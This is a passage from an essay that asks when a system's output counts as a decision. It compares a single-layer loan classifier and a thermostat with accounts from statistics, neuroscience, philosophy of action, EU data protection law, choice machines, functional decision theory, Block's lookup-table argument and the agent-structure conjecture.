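- Tails: log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.223

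The decision variable is the running total of these numbers. A stopping rule determines when to answer. One answers "trick" when the total reaches log 19, or 2.94, answers "fair" when it falls to −2.94, and tosses again while it is between the two. These bounds keep the error rate to no more than about 5 per cent with either coin. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.

Seventeen heads in a row would be enough to answer "trick", and fourteen tails in a row would be enough to answer "fair". Runs like that are rare, so the total usually rises and falls many times before it reaches a bound, and an answer takes about 130 tosses on average. Moving the bounds closer together gives a faster answer but more mistakes.

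Wald also studied rules of this kind. In the general form of his theory, a decision function can call for another observation in response to the data, and a single fixed sample is a special case. Statisticians count both as decisions, but Gold and Shadlen consider the part that takes time essential.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that something like this happens in brains. In one experiment that Gold and Shadlen review, a probe rested on a monkey's finger and vibrated on half the trials, and the monkey reported whether it had felt anything. Neurons in an area that receives touch signals fired more when the vibration was stronger, but their activity only weakly predicted the monkey's answer on a given trial. Neurons in a premotor area, which helps prepare movements, fired strongly when the monkey reported a vibration, even if there had been none. The first group seems to represent the evidence,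 and the second something closer to the verdict. But Gold and Shadlen caution that the second group may represent a decision already made and not the total that led to it.

Even very easy tasks take longer than the brain needs to pass a signal along. When a target appears, people and monkeys take about 200 milliseconds on average to move their eyes to it. The visual signal can reach the areas that control eye movements in under 50 milliseconds, and electrical stimulation of some of those areas moves the eyes in under 40. Together, these steps account for less than half the delay. A simple model explains the delays by a signal that rises at a slightly different speed on each trial and triggers the movement when it reaches a threshold. If the target usually appears on the left, movements to the left start sooner, as though the signal had less far to rise. Gold and Shadlen conclude that even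 the simplest decisions of this type seem to have deliberative elements.

The definition of a decision in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Kiani, 2013) requires a process that runs in a flexible time frame, free from the immediacy of the evidence and from the demands of the action. A reflex doesn't meet this requirement. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the tap determines both that the leg kicks and when it kicks. No evidence builds up, and the kick can't be delayed until a second tap confirms the first.

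The loan unit falls on the same side as the knee because it has no process of arriving at an answer. A sum of −0.5 and a sum of −50 take it equally long and produce the same letter, and it cannot postpone its answer when a case is close. Its arithmetic does not count against it, since neuroscientists use the same arithmetic. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the correct way to combine them is to add their weights and compare the total with a criterion, and a single-layer network can do that.

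The lender could have the system pay out when the sum is above 1, refuse when it is below −1, and otherwise request more documents, which add to the sum or subtract from it. The applicant with −0.5 would then get a request for payslips instead of a refusal. Like the coin test, this system accumulates evidence to a bound. It needs somewhere to keep the running total, but still no hidden layer. A pointer on a dial could do the coin test, with its position serving as both memory and output. It would move up 0.182 for each head and down 0.223 for each tail until it hit a stop at either end.

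The pointer seems to deliberate in Gold and Shadlen's sense. They say that "deliberation" does not imply rational or unemotional thought, only that the decision variable can combine several sources of information over time. Anyone who denies that the pointer decides must require something more than accumulation to a bound. That extra requirement can't be speed or memory, because the pointer already meets the definition's requirements for both.

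### A fly with one option left

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has a different worry, that some of the behaviour biologists call a decision may involve only one option. Brembs (2024), in *What is a decision?*, starts from an experiment on courting fruit flies. If a shape looms like an approaching predator early in courtship, the male stops courting and freezes or flees. When he is close to mating, he keeps courting despite the threat. He seems to weigh the danger against the opportunity and change his mind as the opportunity improves.

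The wiring, however, suggests that by late courtship the fly no longer perceives the threat. Early in courtship, a group of visual neurons responds to the threat and sets off a chain of signals that shuts down the neurons for courting. As courtship advances, other neurons release more and more dopamine, which inhibits the threat-detecting group. Brembs asks where the decision is if the fly perceives only one of the two options. He compares it with a choice between red and white wine that turns out to be a choice between a full glass and an empty one.

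Leeches raise the same problem. A leech normally crawls or swims away from a firm touch, but while it is sucking blood, even the strongest touch won't move it. Feeding releases serotonin, which stops the touch-sensing neurons from passing on their signals. The researchers who discovered this called it a decision.

But shutting out a signal may be how a nervous system weighs it. An animal that does one thing has to suppress the alternative somewhere. In earlier work on swimming and feeding in molluscs, researchers found this suppression close to the neurons that drive the muscles, while in the fly it is closer to the eyes. It isn't obvious why suppressing the alternative nearer the eyes should make the behaviour a reaction rather than a decision.

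The leech is a better case for Brembs, because no touch, however strong, makes any difference. If the animal were weighing the touch against the meal, one would expect a strong enough touch to outweigh it. The loan unit meets this standard of weighing fairly well. The applicant's two missed payments count against her, but her income still counts, and she would have got the loan with the same record if she had earned 2,800 euros a month.

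However, Brembs suggests that neuroscientists might learn more from behaviour that has no outside reason. A fly tethered inside a ping-pong ball keeps producing different flight manoeuvres, though nothing around it changes. Nerve cells taken from a sea slug produce different movement commands in a dish. Philosophers call this kind of behaviour picking, as opposed to choosing for a reason. In these cases the outcome comes from inside the animal and the stimulus can't determine it, whereas the three numbers on the form completely determine what the loan unit does.

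Adding a random number to the sum would easily change that. The outcome would then come partly from within, and nobody could predict it from the form. But an applicant whose loan depended on the random number would have no more reason than before to say that the unit had decided. Brembs would probably want the variation to come from the animal's own activity in some richer sense, which is hard to define. Not everyone accepts picking as a kind of decision. When Brembs asked the neuroscientist John Krakauer whether picking which foot to start walking with is a decision, Krakauer said no, because decisions happen for reasons.

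### Philosophy: forming an intention

Many philosophers of action think of a decision as something a person does in the mind. Alfred Mele holds an influential version of this view, which Shepherd (2014) discusses in *Deciding as Intentional Action*. On Mele's account, to decide to do something is to form an intention to do it, actively and in a single moment. The thinking beforehand is not part of the decision. It begins because the person is uncertain about what to do, and the decision resolves that uncertainty.

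In Shepherd's example, Magic Johnson had an open shot near the end of a 1987 basketball game, but he was rather far from the basket and had six seconds left. He decided not to take it, and four seconds later he scored from much closer. The decision was the moment he formed the intention to hold on to the ball. People also acquire intentions without deciding anything. Someone who always locks the front door when leaving home usually intends to lock it, but has had no question to settle.

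The loan unit fails both conditions, since it has no unsettled question before the form arrives and no intention afterwards. A sum close to zero may make a human observer unsure that the answer is right, but the unit is never unsure what to do. An intention normally stays with a person and guides the action until it is complete, whereas the unit keeps nothing after its output. Shepherd also requires that a system that deliberates be able to bring things to mind without a direct prompt from its surroundings, as a person can think about a promise when nothing in sight is a reminder of it. This rules the unit out even more firmly, because everything that happens in it is a direct response to the form.

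Mele's view of human decisions faces a serious objection. When people act intentionally, they control the action by keeping it in line with what they intend to do. But someone who is still deciding intends only to decide what to do. This intention doesn't specify one option, so it can't guide the person to that option. It is therefore unclear how people control which option they decide on, and perhaps they don't. The philosopher Galen Strawson has described most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to the view that a decision is just the automatic end of a period of thought.

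Shepherd replies that skilled action often works without a detailed aim. A woman dancing freely doesn't plan each swing of her hips, yet she swings them intentionally, because her general intention to dance and her attention to the music both help produce the movement. In the same way, a person who intends to decide what to do can use practised ways of thinking, such as imagining and comparing. The person can then notice that one plan looks good enough and form the intention to follow it. The content of the decision comes from the plan the person is attending to.

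This answer is plausible, although it relies heavily on thinking being like dancing. The objection makes human decisions more like reflexes, but it does very little to show that the loan unit makes decisions, because the unit has only a last step with no reasoning before it. Strawson's reflex still comes at the end of a course of reasoning, and Wu allows that people control that reasoning even if they don't control its end.

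### Law: what the output does to someone

European law focuses on a decision's effect on the person concerned. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, so the loan unit's refusal counts if no human intervenes. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sends the score to lenders. After a lender turned a woman down, SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on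 it. The ruling depended on the score's effect, since the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time the score was poor. The method of calculation mattered only in that it was automated and used personal data, which nobody disputed. The judges did not examine the formula, whose weights SCHUFA had kept secret. They were also concerned that, on a narrower reading, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank would not have the information. If the loan unit sent its sum of −0.5 to a separate bank, producing that sum would be a decision in this sense if the bank nearly always followed it, but perhaps not if a clerk really considered each case afresh.

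### The usages side by side

None of these usages refers to a hidden layer. If the lender replaced its unit with a deep feedforward network that also turned each form directly into a yes or a no, the statistician, the neuroscientist and the judge would all give the same answers. Wald's definition, Gold and Shadlen's, and the court's also don't explicitly require a system to work out the outcome of each option, which many people would regard as central to deciding. Cell biologists use the word in their own sense, under which even a virus can decide.

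| Usage | What a decision requires | Is the loan unit's refusal a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics (Wald) | A rule that gives an act for every possible observation | Yes |
| AI textbooks | A system that senses and acts, for which a condition-action rule is enough | Yes |
| Neuroscience (Gold and Shadlen) | A process that combines information over time and ends in commitment, on a schedule that the input does not dictate | No |
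| Neurobiology (Brembs) | At least two real options | Unclear: all the inputs count, but together they dictate the output |
| Philosophy of action (Mele) | Actively forming an intention, which settles uncertainty about what to do | No |
| EU data protection law (CJEU) | For an automated decision, a result of solely automated processing that affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way | Yes, if nobody intervenes or if the lender draws strongly on it |

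## Must a system compare options in order to decide?

Many people would say that deciding means comparing at least two options and picking one. The loan unit compares a sum with zero, but it never compares paying out with refusing. Nothing in it represents what will happen to the lender or the applicant in either case. The lack of any such comparison or representation is a better reason not to call its output a decision than the lack of a hidden layer, because we can say what the missing part would do.

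### The blue-minimising robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward a fixed distance, sweeps its camera around and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue part of the picture and moves on. The program does nothing else, and a single threshold unit could control when the laser fires. Anyone who watched the robot for a while would probably say that it wanted to get rid of blue things.

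Alexander then imagines the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. A machine that aimed to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector, but the robot shoots through the hologram every time it enters the room. If someone fits an inverting lens to its camera, so that yellow things look blue, it starts shooting yellow things without resisting the lens or correcting for it. Even when Alexander adds a module with human intelligence that understands how holograms work, the robot still fires at the hologram, because the firing rule takes no input from the module. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything and calls it a "behavior-executor". Sotala, who defended calling a thermostat an agent, cites the robot as an earlier sign that describing things as agents can mislead.

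However, the hologram alone does not prove that the robot fails to compare options, because a system can compare options and still act stupidly. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai proposed a robot that considers consequences but represents its surroundings very crudely, as a flat grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it prefers fewer blue cells. This robot also fires at the hologram for ever, because its prediction never changes.

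If a programmer changed the grid robot to predict that shooting would create more blue cells, it would stop shooting. The original robot can't be stopped this way because it makes no predictions.

### Choice machines

The AI theorist Gary Drescher, who argues in *Good and Real* (2006) that free choice can arise from deterministic mechanisms, calls a system like the grid robot a choice machine. Its opposite is a situation-action machine, which follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Daniel Dennett, who borrowed the distinction, compares a situation-action machine in the Reason interview *Pulling Our Own Strings* to a person who carries a list of rules in a wallet and consults it whenever something important comes up, without knowing the reason for any rule. A choice machine works out what would probably happen under each option, then chooses according to how much it values the results.

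Anna Salamon, who has written about designing artificial agents, divided the procedure for comparing options into "could", "would" and "should". The machine lists the actions it could take, estimates the payoff each would bring, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Thermostats and rivers change the world without doing any of this. A programmer can attach invented payoffs to an invented list of actions, so the procedure is useful only if the estimates are roughly right.

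Two hypothetical robots come to the same fork in a corridor every morning. There is usually food on the left, and both turn left, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them. The reflex robot has one input, J, which is 1 at the fork, and it turns left when J − 0.5 is above zero. The choice machine stores two probabilities, a 0.9 chance of food on the left and a 0.1 chance on the right. It values food at 10, so left scores 9 and right scores 1, and it turns left because that score is higher.

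One night, someone moves the food to the right and sends both robots a message about the move. The choice machine swaps its two probabilities. Left now scores 1 and right scores 9, so it turns right the next morning, even though it has never found food there. The reflex robot turns left, because J − 0.5 is still 0.5. Its rule doesn't take the message as an input, so it will keep turning left until someone changes its weights.

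This comparison is slightly unfair, because the reflex robot had no way to receive messages. We can add an input M, which is 1 when the robot receives a message that the food is on the right and 0 otherwise, and have the robot turn left when J − M − 0.5 is above zero. It then turns right as soon as it gets the message, and it still has no hidden layer. Responding correctly to one piece of news is therefore weak evidence that a system compares options, since a designer who expects the news can add an input for it.

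The task becomes harder when both the position of the food and the robot's needs can change. Suppose there are nuts on one side and berries on the other, and the robot sometimes needs nuts and sometimes berries.

| Nuts are on the | Robot needs | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Nuts | Left |
| Left | Berries | Right |
| Right | Nuts | Right |
| Right | Berries | Left |

This is the reverse of exclusive-or, so no single-layer network can compute it from these two inputs. If the nuts always stay on the left, the turn depends only on what the robot needs, and one threshold unit is enough. One unit is also enough if the robot always needs nuts and only their position changes. A single layer fails only when both can change. The choice machine can handle both changing because it looks up the food on each side and that food's current value, then compares the two values.

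So hidden layers have a real but limited connection to choosing. A network with two hidden units could also get all four cases right, with one unit for "nuts on the left and needed" and one for "berries on the left and needed". The hidden layer makes the right behaviour possible, but the network isn't a choice machine, because it only stores the combinations that call for a left turn and doesn't represent what turning left would lead to.

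### Three conditions for agency

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, define agency in a way that closely matches the choice machine. They needed a strict definition to test against physics. In their view, deliberation involves an agent copying its model of the world for each option and modelling a different action in each copy. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, which is one of their reasons for concluding that a purely quantum system can't be an agent.

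Their definition sets three conditions. An agent can form an internal picture of its surroundings, called a world-model. It can work out from that picture what each available action would probably lead to. And it can dependably carry out the one with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. In their example, someone chooses between walking to campus and taking the bus. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 in the dry. With an 80 per cent chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is

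(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

If the bus scores higher than −3, the rational choice is the bus.

Adlam and colleagues consider a thermostat agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense. It builds no world-model, so it cannot evaluate its actions. It is less clear whether it also fails to perform the best action reliably. In an ordinary house, it takes the better of its two actions almost every time, but only because someone else worked out beforehand which one was better. If its heating signal starts an air conditioner instead, it reliably takes the worse action.

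A more elaborate single-layer network comes closer, because the calculation that gives −3 is a weighted sum. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 can be the weights, and the values −5 and 5 the inputs. One output unit computes the expected utility of walking, another does the same for the bus, and the network takes the action with the larger sum. If its owner stopped minding the rain, the inputs would change and the network might switch to walking. On a generous reading, this network evaluates alternatives and picks the best one without a hidden layer.

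But it still fails the world-model condition, because its beliefs about the weather are fixed in its weights and no forecast can change them. If the probability of rain were also an input, the system would have to multiply one input by another, which a weighted sum can't do. The nuts and berries example is the simplest case of this problem.

Adlam and colleagues accept that, outside quantum physics, the boundary is a matter of degree. A small network may do little more than fit a curve to its data, but a large one trained on complex data is likely to develop internal structure that works as a world-model. They rely on a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of those environments. The proof doesn't show that a thermostat has a model, because keeping one room warm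 is not a task of that kind.

If a decision requires a comparison, people don't decide a lot of what they do. Adlam and colleagues admit that people rarely make precise calculations of this sort. A driver who brakes for a child has no time to list the alternatives, and people often pick by gut feeling and invent their reasons afterwards. One might object that this makes the definition too strict, but the result isn't absurd, since people already say they did something "out of habit" to mean roughly that they didn't decide to do it.

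### Rats and spoiled pellets

Psychologists can change how much a rat values its food. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did so in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food pellet and received a second kind whether they pressed or not. Later, with no lever available, the experimenters followed one kind of pellet with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill and puts them off what they have just eaten. Some rats got the injection after the pellets they had worked for, and others got it after the second kind. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

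The rats pressed less if the pellets they had worked for were the spoiled kind. Both groups had been ill, so general sickness can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that the lever produced something nasty, because pressing it had no effect. If past rewards had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the illness would not have changed that link. The rats must have kept some record of which pellet the lever produced and combined it with the pellet's new value.

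This result doesn't show that the rats compared options. A single threshold unit would pass the same test if one of its inputs were the pellet's current appeal, because the illness would lower that input and therefore the sum. It is still impressive that the rats learned to link pressing the lever to the pellet's appeal, since their ancestors had never encountered such a lever. The experiment is strong evidence that rats remember what their actions lead to, but weaker evidence that they compare actions.

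Adams reported in 1982 that longer training removed the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets were spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. With enough training, a rat seemed to change from a choice machine into a situation-action machine.

Other researchers have had trouble producing such habits. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) described five experiments in which longer training failed to produce them in people. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats with two levers for two different foods still responded to devaluation after long training, perhaps because having a real alternative keeps the outcomes relevant. A failed devaluation test is also poor evidence of a reflex, because a person who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may have forgotten which snack lost its value.

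### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself for ever

In a famous story, the digger wasp Sphex seemed to be a clear case of an animal that only follows rules. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, she does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both used the wasp as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone tests it.

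In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traced the story to its origins and found that the evidence was much messier. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the repetition in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about forty times with the same result. But wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later studies, the last of them by Jane Brockmann in 1985, also found that the number of repetitions varied a lot.

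Even forty repetitions would not have shown whether the wasp was a reactive system or a choice machine. A reactive system could produce the behaviour with two rules, "if the cricket is at the entrance, inspect" and "if it is further away, drag it to the entrance". But a choice machine might behave the same way if it predicted that something could have entered the burrow while it was away. A better experiment would change the result of inspecting and see whether the wasp stopped inspecting.

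### Does a deterministic machine have options?

One objection to treating choice machines as special is that, given the same program, model and inputs, a choice machine always produces the same action, just as a thermostat does. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) anticipated the complaint that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything else.

Yudkowsky explains "could" by describing how a search works. A planning program marks its present situation as reachable, then repeatedly marks every situation that an available action would lead to from one already marked. At the fork, it marks the left-hand and right-hand rooms but not the room behind a locked door, then ranks the rooms it has marked. "I could have turned right" means that the search reached the right-hand room, which is true even if the ranking was always going to favour the left. A thermostat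 has no such search, so when people say it could have stayed off, the possibility exists only in their description.

Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes in advance everything that will happen, but the creature still does better by working out where each step would lead than by stepping at random or deciding that there is no point in doing anything. Drescher treats choice as a kind of computation, which takes place even though its result is already fixed, just as a person can add up a list of numbers even though the total is already fixed.

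If the machine is certain to turn left, asking what would happen if it turned right is asking about something impossible. In practice, the machine can work out the result of turning right in a model that leaves its own action open, when it has not yet computed which action it will take. But it must choose by comparing results, not by predicting its own choice. A machine that did whatever it predicted it would do could make any prediction come true, much as a calculator that showed "whatever I show for 2 + 2" could show any number.

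Dennett replies that people confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that something will happen whatever anyone does. In the interview with Reason, his example is a baseball that is "going to" hit your head until you see it and duck. Ducking may be as determined as the throw, but it still prevents the ball from hitting you. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) describes free will as a powerful ability to control oneself, which depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism.

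List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that real alternatives exist at a higher level of description. "A robot at the fork with a low battery" may fit a million exact states of the robot's circuits, some of which lead to a left turn and some to a right. Both turns are therefore possible given the description, even though each exact state allows only one. List holds that the possibilities that matter to choice are those at the level where we explain a system as an agent, and that such explanations always assume the system has options.

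But it is easy to get alternatives by describing a system roughly. "A cloudy afternoon" also fits some exact states that lead to rain and others that don't, and nobody thinks the sky has a choice. List avoids this result by also requiring beliefs and goals that control the action, and it is mainly these requirements that distinguish a choice machine from a cloud. The determinism objection therefore doesn't support the claim that a thermostat decides. If the objection fails, the thermostat still hasn't compared anything, and if it succeeds, it applies equally to the choice machine and, in a deterministic world, to people.

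### Decisions as outputs of functions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory lets us call an output a decision regardless of what kind of device produced it. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which can run in several places at once. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output would have the best results across all the places where the function runs.

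Functional decision theory is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or the closed box and a visible 1,000 dollars. Earlier, a predictor simulated you in detail and put a million dollars in the closed box only if the simulated you took that box alone. The contents are now fixed, so taking both always gets you 1,000 dollars more than taking the closed box alone. Under functional decision theory, you should still take only the closed box, because you and the simulation compute the same function. If that function's output is to take one box, the million is there.

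Schwarz's critical discussion *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The standard view is that it is rational to take both, even though almost everyone who does leaves with only 1,000 dollars and almost everyone who takes one leaves with a million. Defenders of functional decision theory judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent, so they recommend taking one box here too.

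On this usage, it shouldn't matter whether a brain, a simulation or a row of threshold units computes the function. Suppose the choice machine at the fork works out the best turn for every message it might receive about the food's position, and an engineer then builds a single-layer network that gives the same turns. The network doesn't compare any options when it reaches the fork. Yet if the decision is the function's output, the network seems to produce the decision as fully as the choice machine did.

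The network and the choice machine compute the same function if only inputs and outputs matter, but not if the steps matter too, because only the choice machine's steps include a comparison. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar worry with two calculators that are alike except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. It is unclear whether they run the same algorithm, and the answer may depend on what their users take the minus sign to mean.

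The theory also needs an account of what would happen if a function gave a different output from its actual one. This is stranger than asking what would happen if a robot turned right, because it is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, considers this one of the theory's main problems, and the theory's defenders admit they have no satisfactory account.

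Functional decision theory gives more support to the claim that the single-layer network makes decisions than to the general case for counting thermostats as decision-makers. The theory gives a reason to ignore where and when a comparison takes place, but it still requires one, because its central question is which output would be best. In the case of the network at the fork, a choice machine made that comparison. If having an input and an output were enough without any comparison, a falling rock would also be making a decision.

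## If two systems behave alike, can only one of them be deciding?

The single-layer network at the fork and the choice machine it copies make the same turn after every message about the food. If only the choice machine decides, they must differ internally, perhaps because it has a hidden layer. However, a hidden layer without thresholds can do no more than a single layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units of this kind. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. The output unit gives them weights of 3 and 1:

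3(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 4x₁ + 2x₂

A single unit with weights of 4 and 2 gives the same output as the network with a hidden layer, whatever the input. Any linear network with a hidden layer can be replaced in this way, whatever its size. If W₁ is the table of weights leading into the hidden layer and W₂ is the table leading out of it, their product is a single table W, and W₂W₁x = Wx for every input x. Two networks can therefore behave identically even though only one has a hidden layer.

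Thresholds stop the layers from merging like this, but they don't guarantee that adding a hidden layer changes what a system does. We could give the thermostat a hidden unit that outputs 1 below 20 degrees, and connect it with a weight of 1 to an output unit with a bias of −0.5. The output unit then copies the hidden unit. The thermostat now has a hidden layer but heats the room exactly as before, and it would be odd to think it had started making decisions.

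### A lookup table with hidden units

A hidden layer can even hold a lookup table. For the staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up, the table has four rows, and each row gets its own hidden unit:

| Switches in this row | Weights on the two switches | Bias | Weight to the output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Up, down | 1, −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Down, up | −1, 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
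| Up, up | 1, 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

For any setting of the switches, one hidden unit has a sum of 0.5 and comes on, while the other three have sums below zero and stay off. The output unit has a bias of −0.5, so the light comes on when the active row has an output weight of 1. The network therefore only looks up its answer. The same method works for any list of yes-or-no inputs. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 for every input that is "yes" in its row and −1 for every input that is "no", and its bias is 0.5 minus the number of yeses.

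This method needs an impractically large table, even for small images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a full table needs a row for each. Writing a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. A single threshold unit for the same images needs only 101 numbers, one weight per pixel and a bias. To determine whether more than half the pixels are black, the unit can use a weight of 1 for every pixel and a bias of −50, and it will give the same answers as the table.

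The unit can be so small because it applies one simple rule to all the images. It can't compute rules that aren't linearly separable, whereas the table can hold any rule, even one with no pattern. In this example the system without a hidden layer seems, if anything, cleverer. But nobody would say that only one of them decides whether the image is mostly black, so we need a case in which the behaviour itself looks thoughtful.

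### Block's talking machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not scoring high on a test.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

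Block's machine could give a judge reasonable replies on any subject for an hour, yet he concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It is a lookup table in which each row is a conversation history, so it has memory, but nothing in it works out what a reply means or what it might lead to.

Block argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people wrote its program. His argument therefore doesn't imply that every computer program is stupid. When his own machine makes a good pun, however, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

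Block thought that Martians with quite different mental processes could be as intelligent as we are. He claimed only that some kinds of process don't count as intelligence, however good their results, and that searching through stored conversations is one of them.

### Could the table exist?

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossible. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, the list would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing the conversations as a branching tree avoids a lot of duplication, but the tree still grows enormously with each exchange.

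Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. One imaginary counterexample can refute a definition, but it does little to weaken a test. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) discusses two replies of this kind. Copeland and Proudfoot hold that the table matters only if Alan Turing meant his conversation test as a definition of thinking, which they deny. Dowe and Hájek would also require the program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

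A size limit excludes the table. But Block had already considered a similar amendment, which requires a system to give sensible replies without letting its search grow explosively. He seems right to say that anyone who adds such a condition agrees with him that behaviour alone isn't enough, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

McDermott objected that nobody has to think up the replies. Suppose that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then turn the program into a table by working out its replies in advance, much as ordinary software sometimes stores a result instead of recalculating it. The table would be an optimised version of the program. McDermott argued that we should credit this version with whatever mental states we credit to the program, and that people dismiss it because they look at the trivial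 search routine and ignore the enormous table it searches.

One of his details seems to me to count against his argument when it is applied to decisions. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A judge would notice if the machine didn't, so each entry in the table has to record when to print each character. The machine therefore reproduces her pauses for calculation, but it isn't calculating during them.

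Optimising a program preserves its outputs but not its steps. Someone who reads 391 off a card when asked for 17 × 23 gives the right answer without multiplying. Like the single-layer network at the fork, Block's table compares no options when it acts, even if someone compared them when compiling it. His example is therefore a stronger argument about deciding than about intelligence. "Intelligence" might name a capacity, which the table arguably has, but "deciding" usually names an event, which doesn't happen when the table acts.

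### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent somewhere?

A lookup table that can converse for an hour does not arise by chance. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might have a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This is close to the architecture of a choice machine.

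Garrabrant did not accept the giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because producing one might require a search by something with an agent-like architecture. He gave a similar answer about a program that prints every possible table, since someone would still have to pick out the one that behaves like an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allowed the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to your attention.

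This rescues the conjecture but makes it less informative. One person in the discussion asked whether the digger wasp might be part of a larger agent whose search had taken place among its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution. But the same person noted that if any information about an outcome counts as a model, and any process that yields such information counts as a search, the conjecture is more or less guaranteed to be true. On that reading, a thermostat fits the conjecture because engineers designed it. We may still learn something from the conjecture about where well-adapted things come from, but we can no longer use it to tell whether a particular system makes decisions.

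John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, described his own version of the question and offered a bounty for progress on it. A commenter on the post suggested a virus as a possible counterexample. A virus released into a large population might steer everyone towards coughing, although it is not a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks its actions for their expected results. The commenter added that one might say a consequentialist had to build the virus. But only evolution could have built a natural virus, so this reply again depends on how broadly we define a search.

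Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asked the more modest question of when behaviour implies structure. We can picture this as filtering a large class of systems to keep only those that behave like agents, then checking whether they are also built like agents. Altair admitted that there was no theorem yet, nor even a conjecture precise enough to prove or refute. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a group that works on the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably" has agent-like structure.

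The "probably" allows for Block's machine, which a size limit might rule out. Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful for AI safety. If the conjecture is mostly true, observers could use a system's behaviour alone to set a bound on how agent-like it is. If it is false, a system could perform reliably across many environments without being an agent internally, and Dovetail would expect such a system to be less dangerous.

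### Hard-coding a strategy

A puzzle set in Conway's Game of Life shows how a search might disappear from a system altogether. Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Under these rules, people have built working computers out of patterns of cells.

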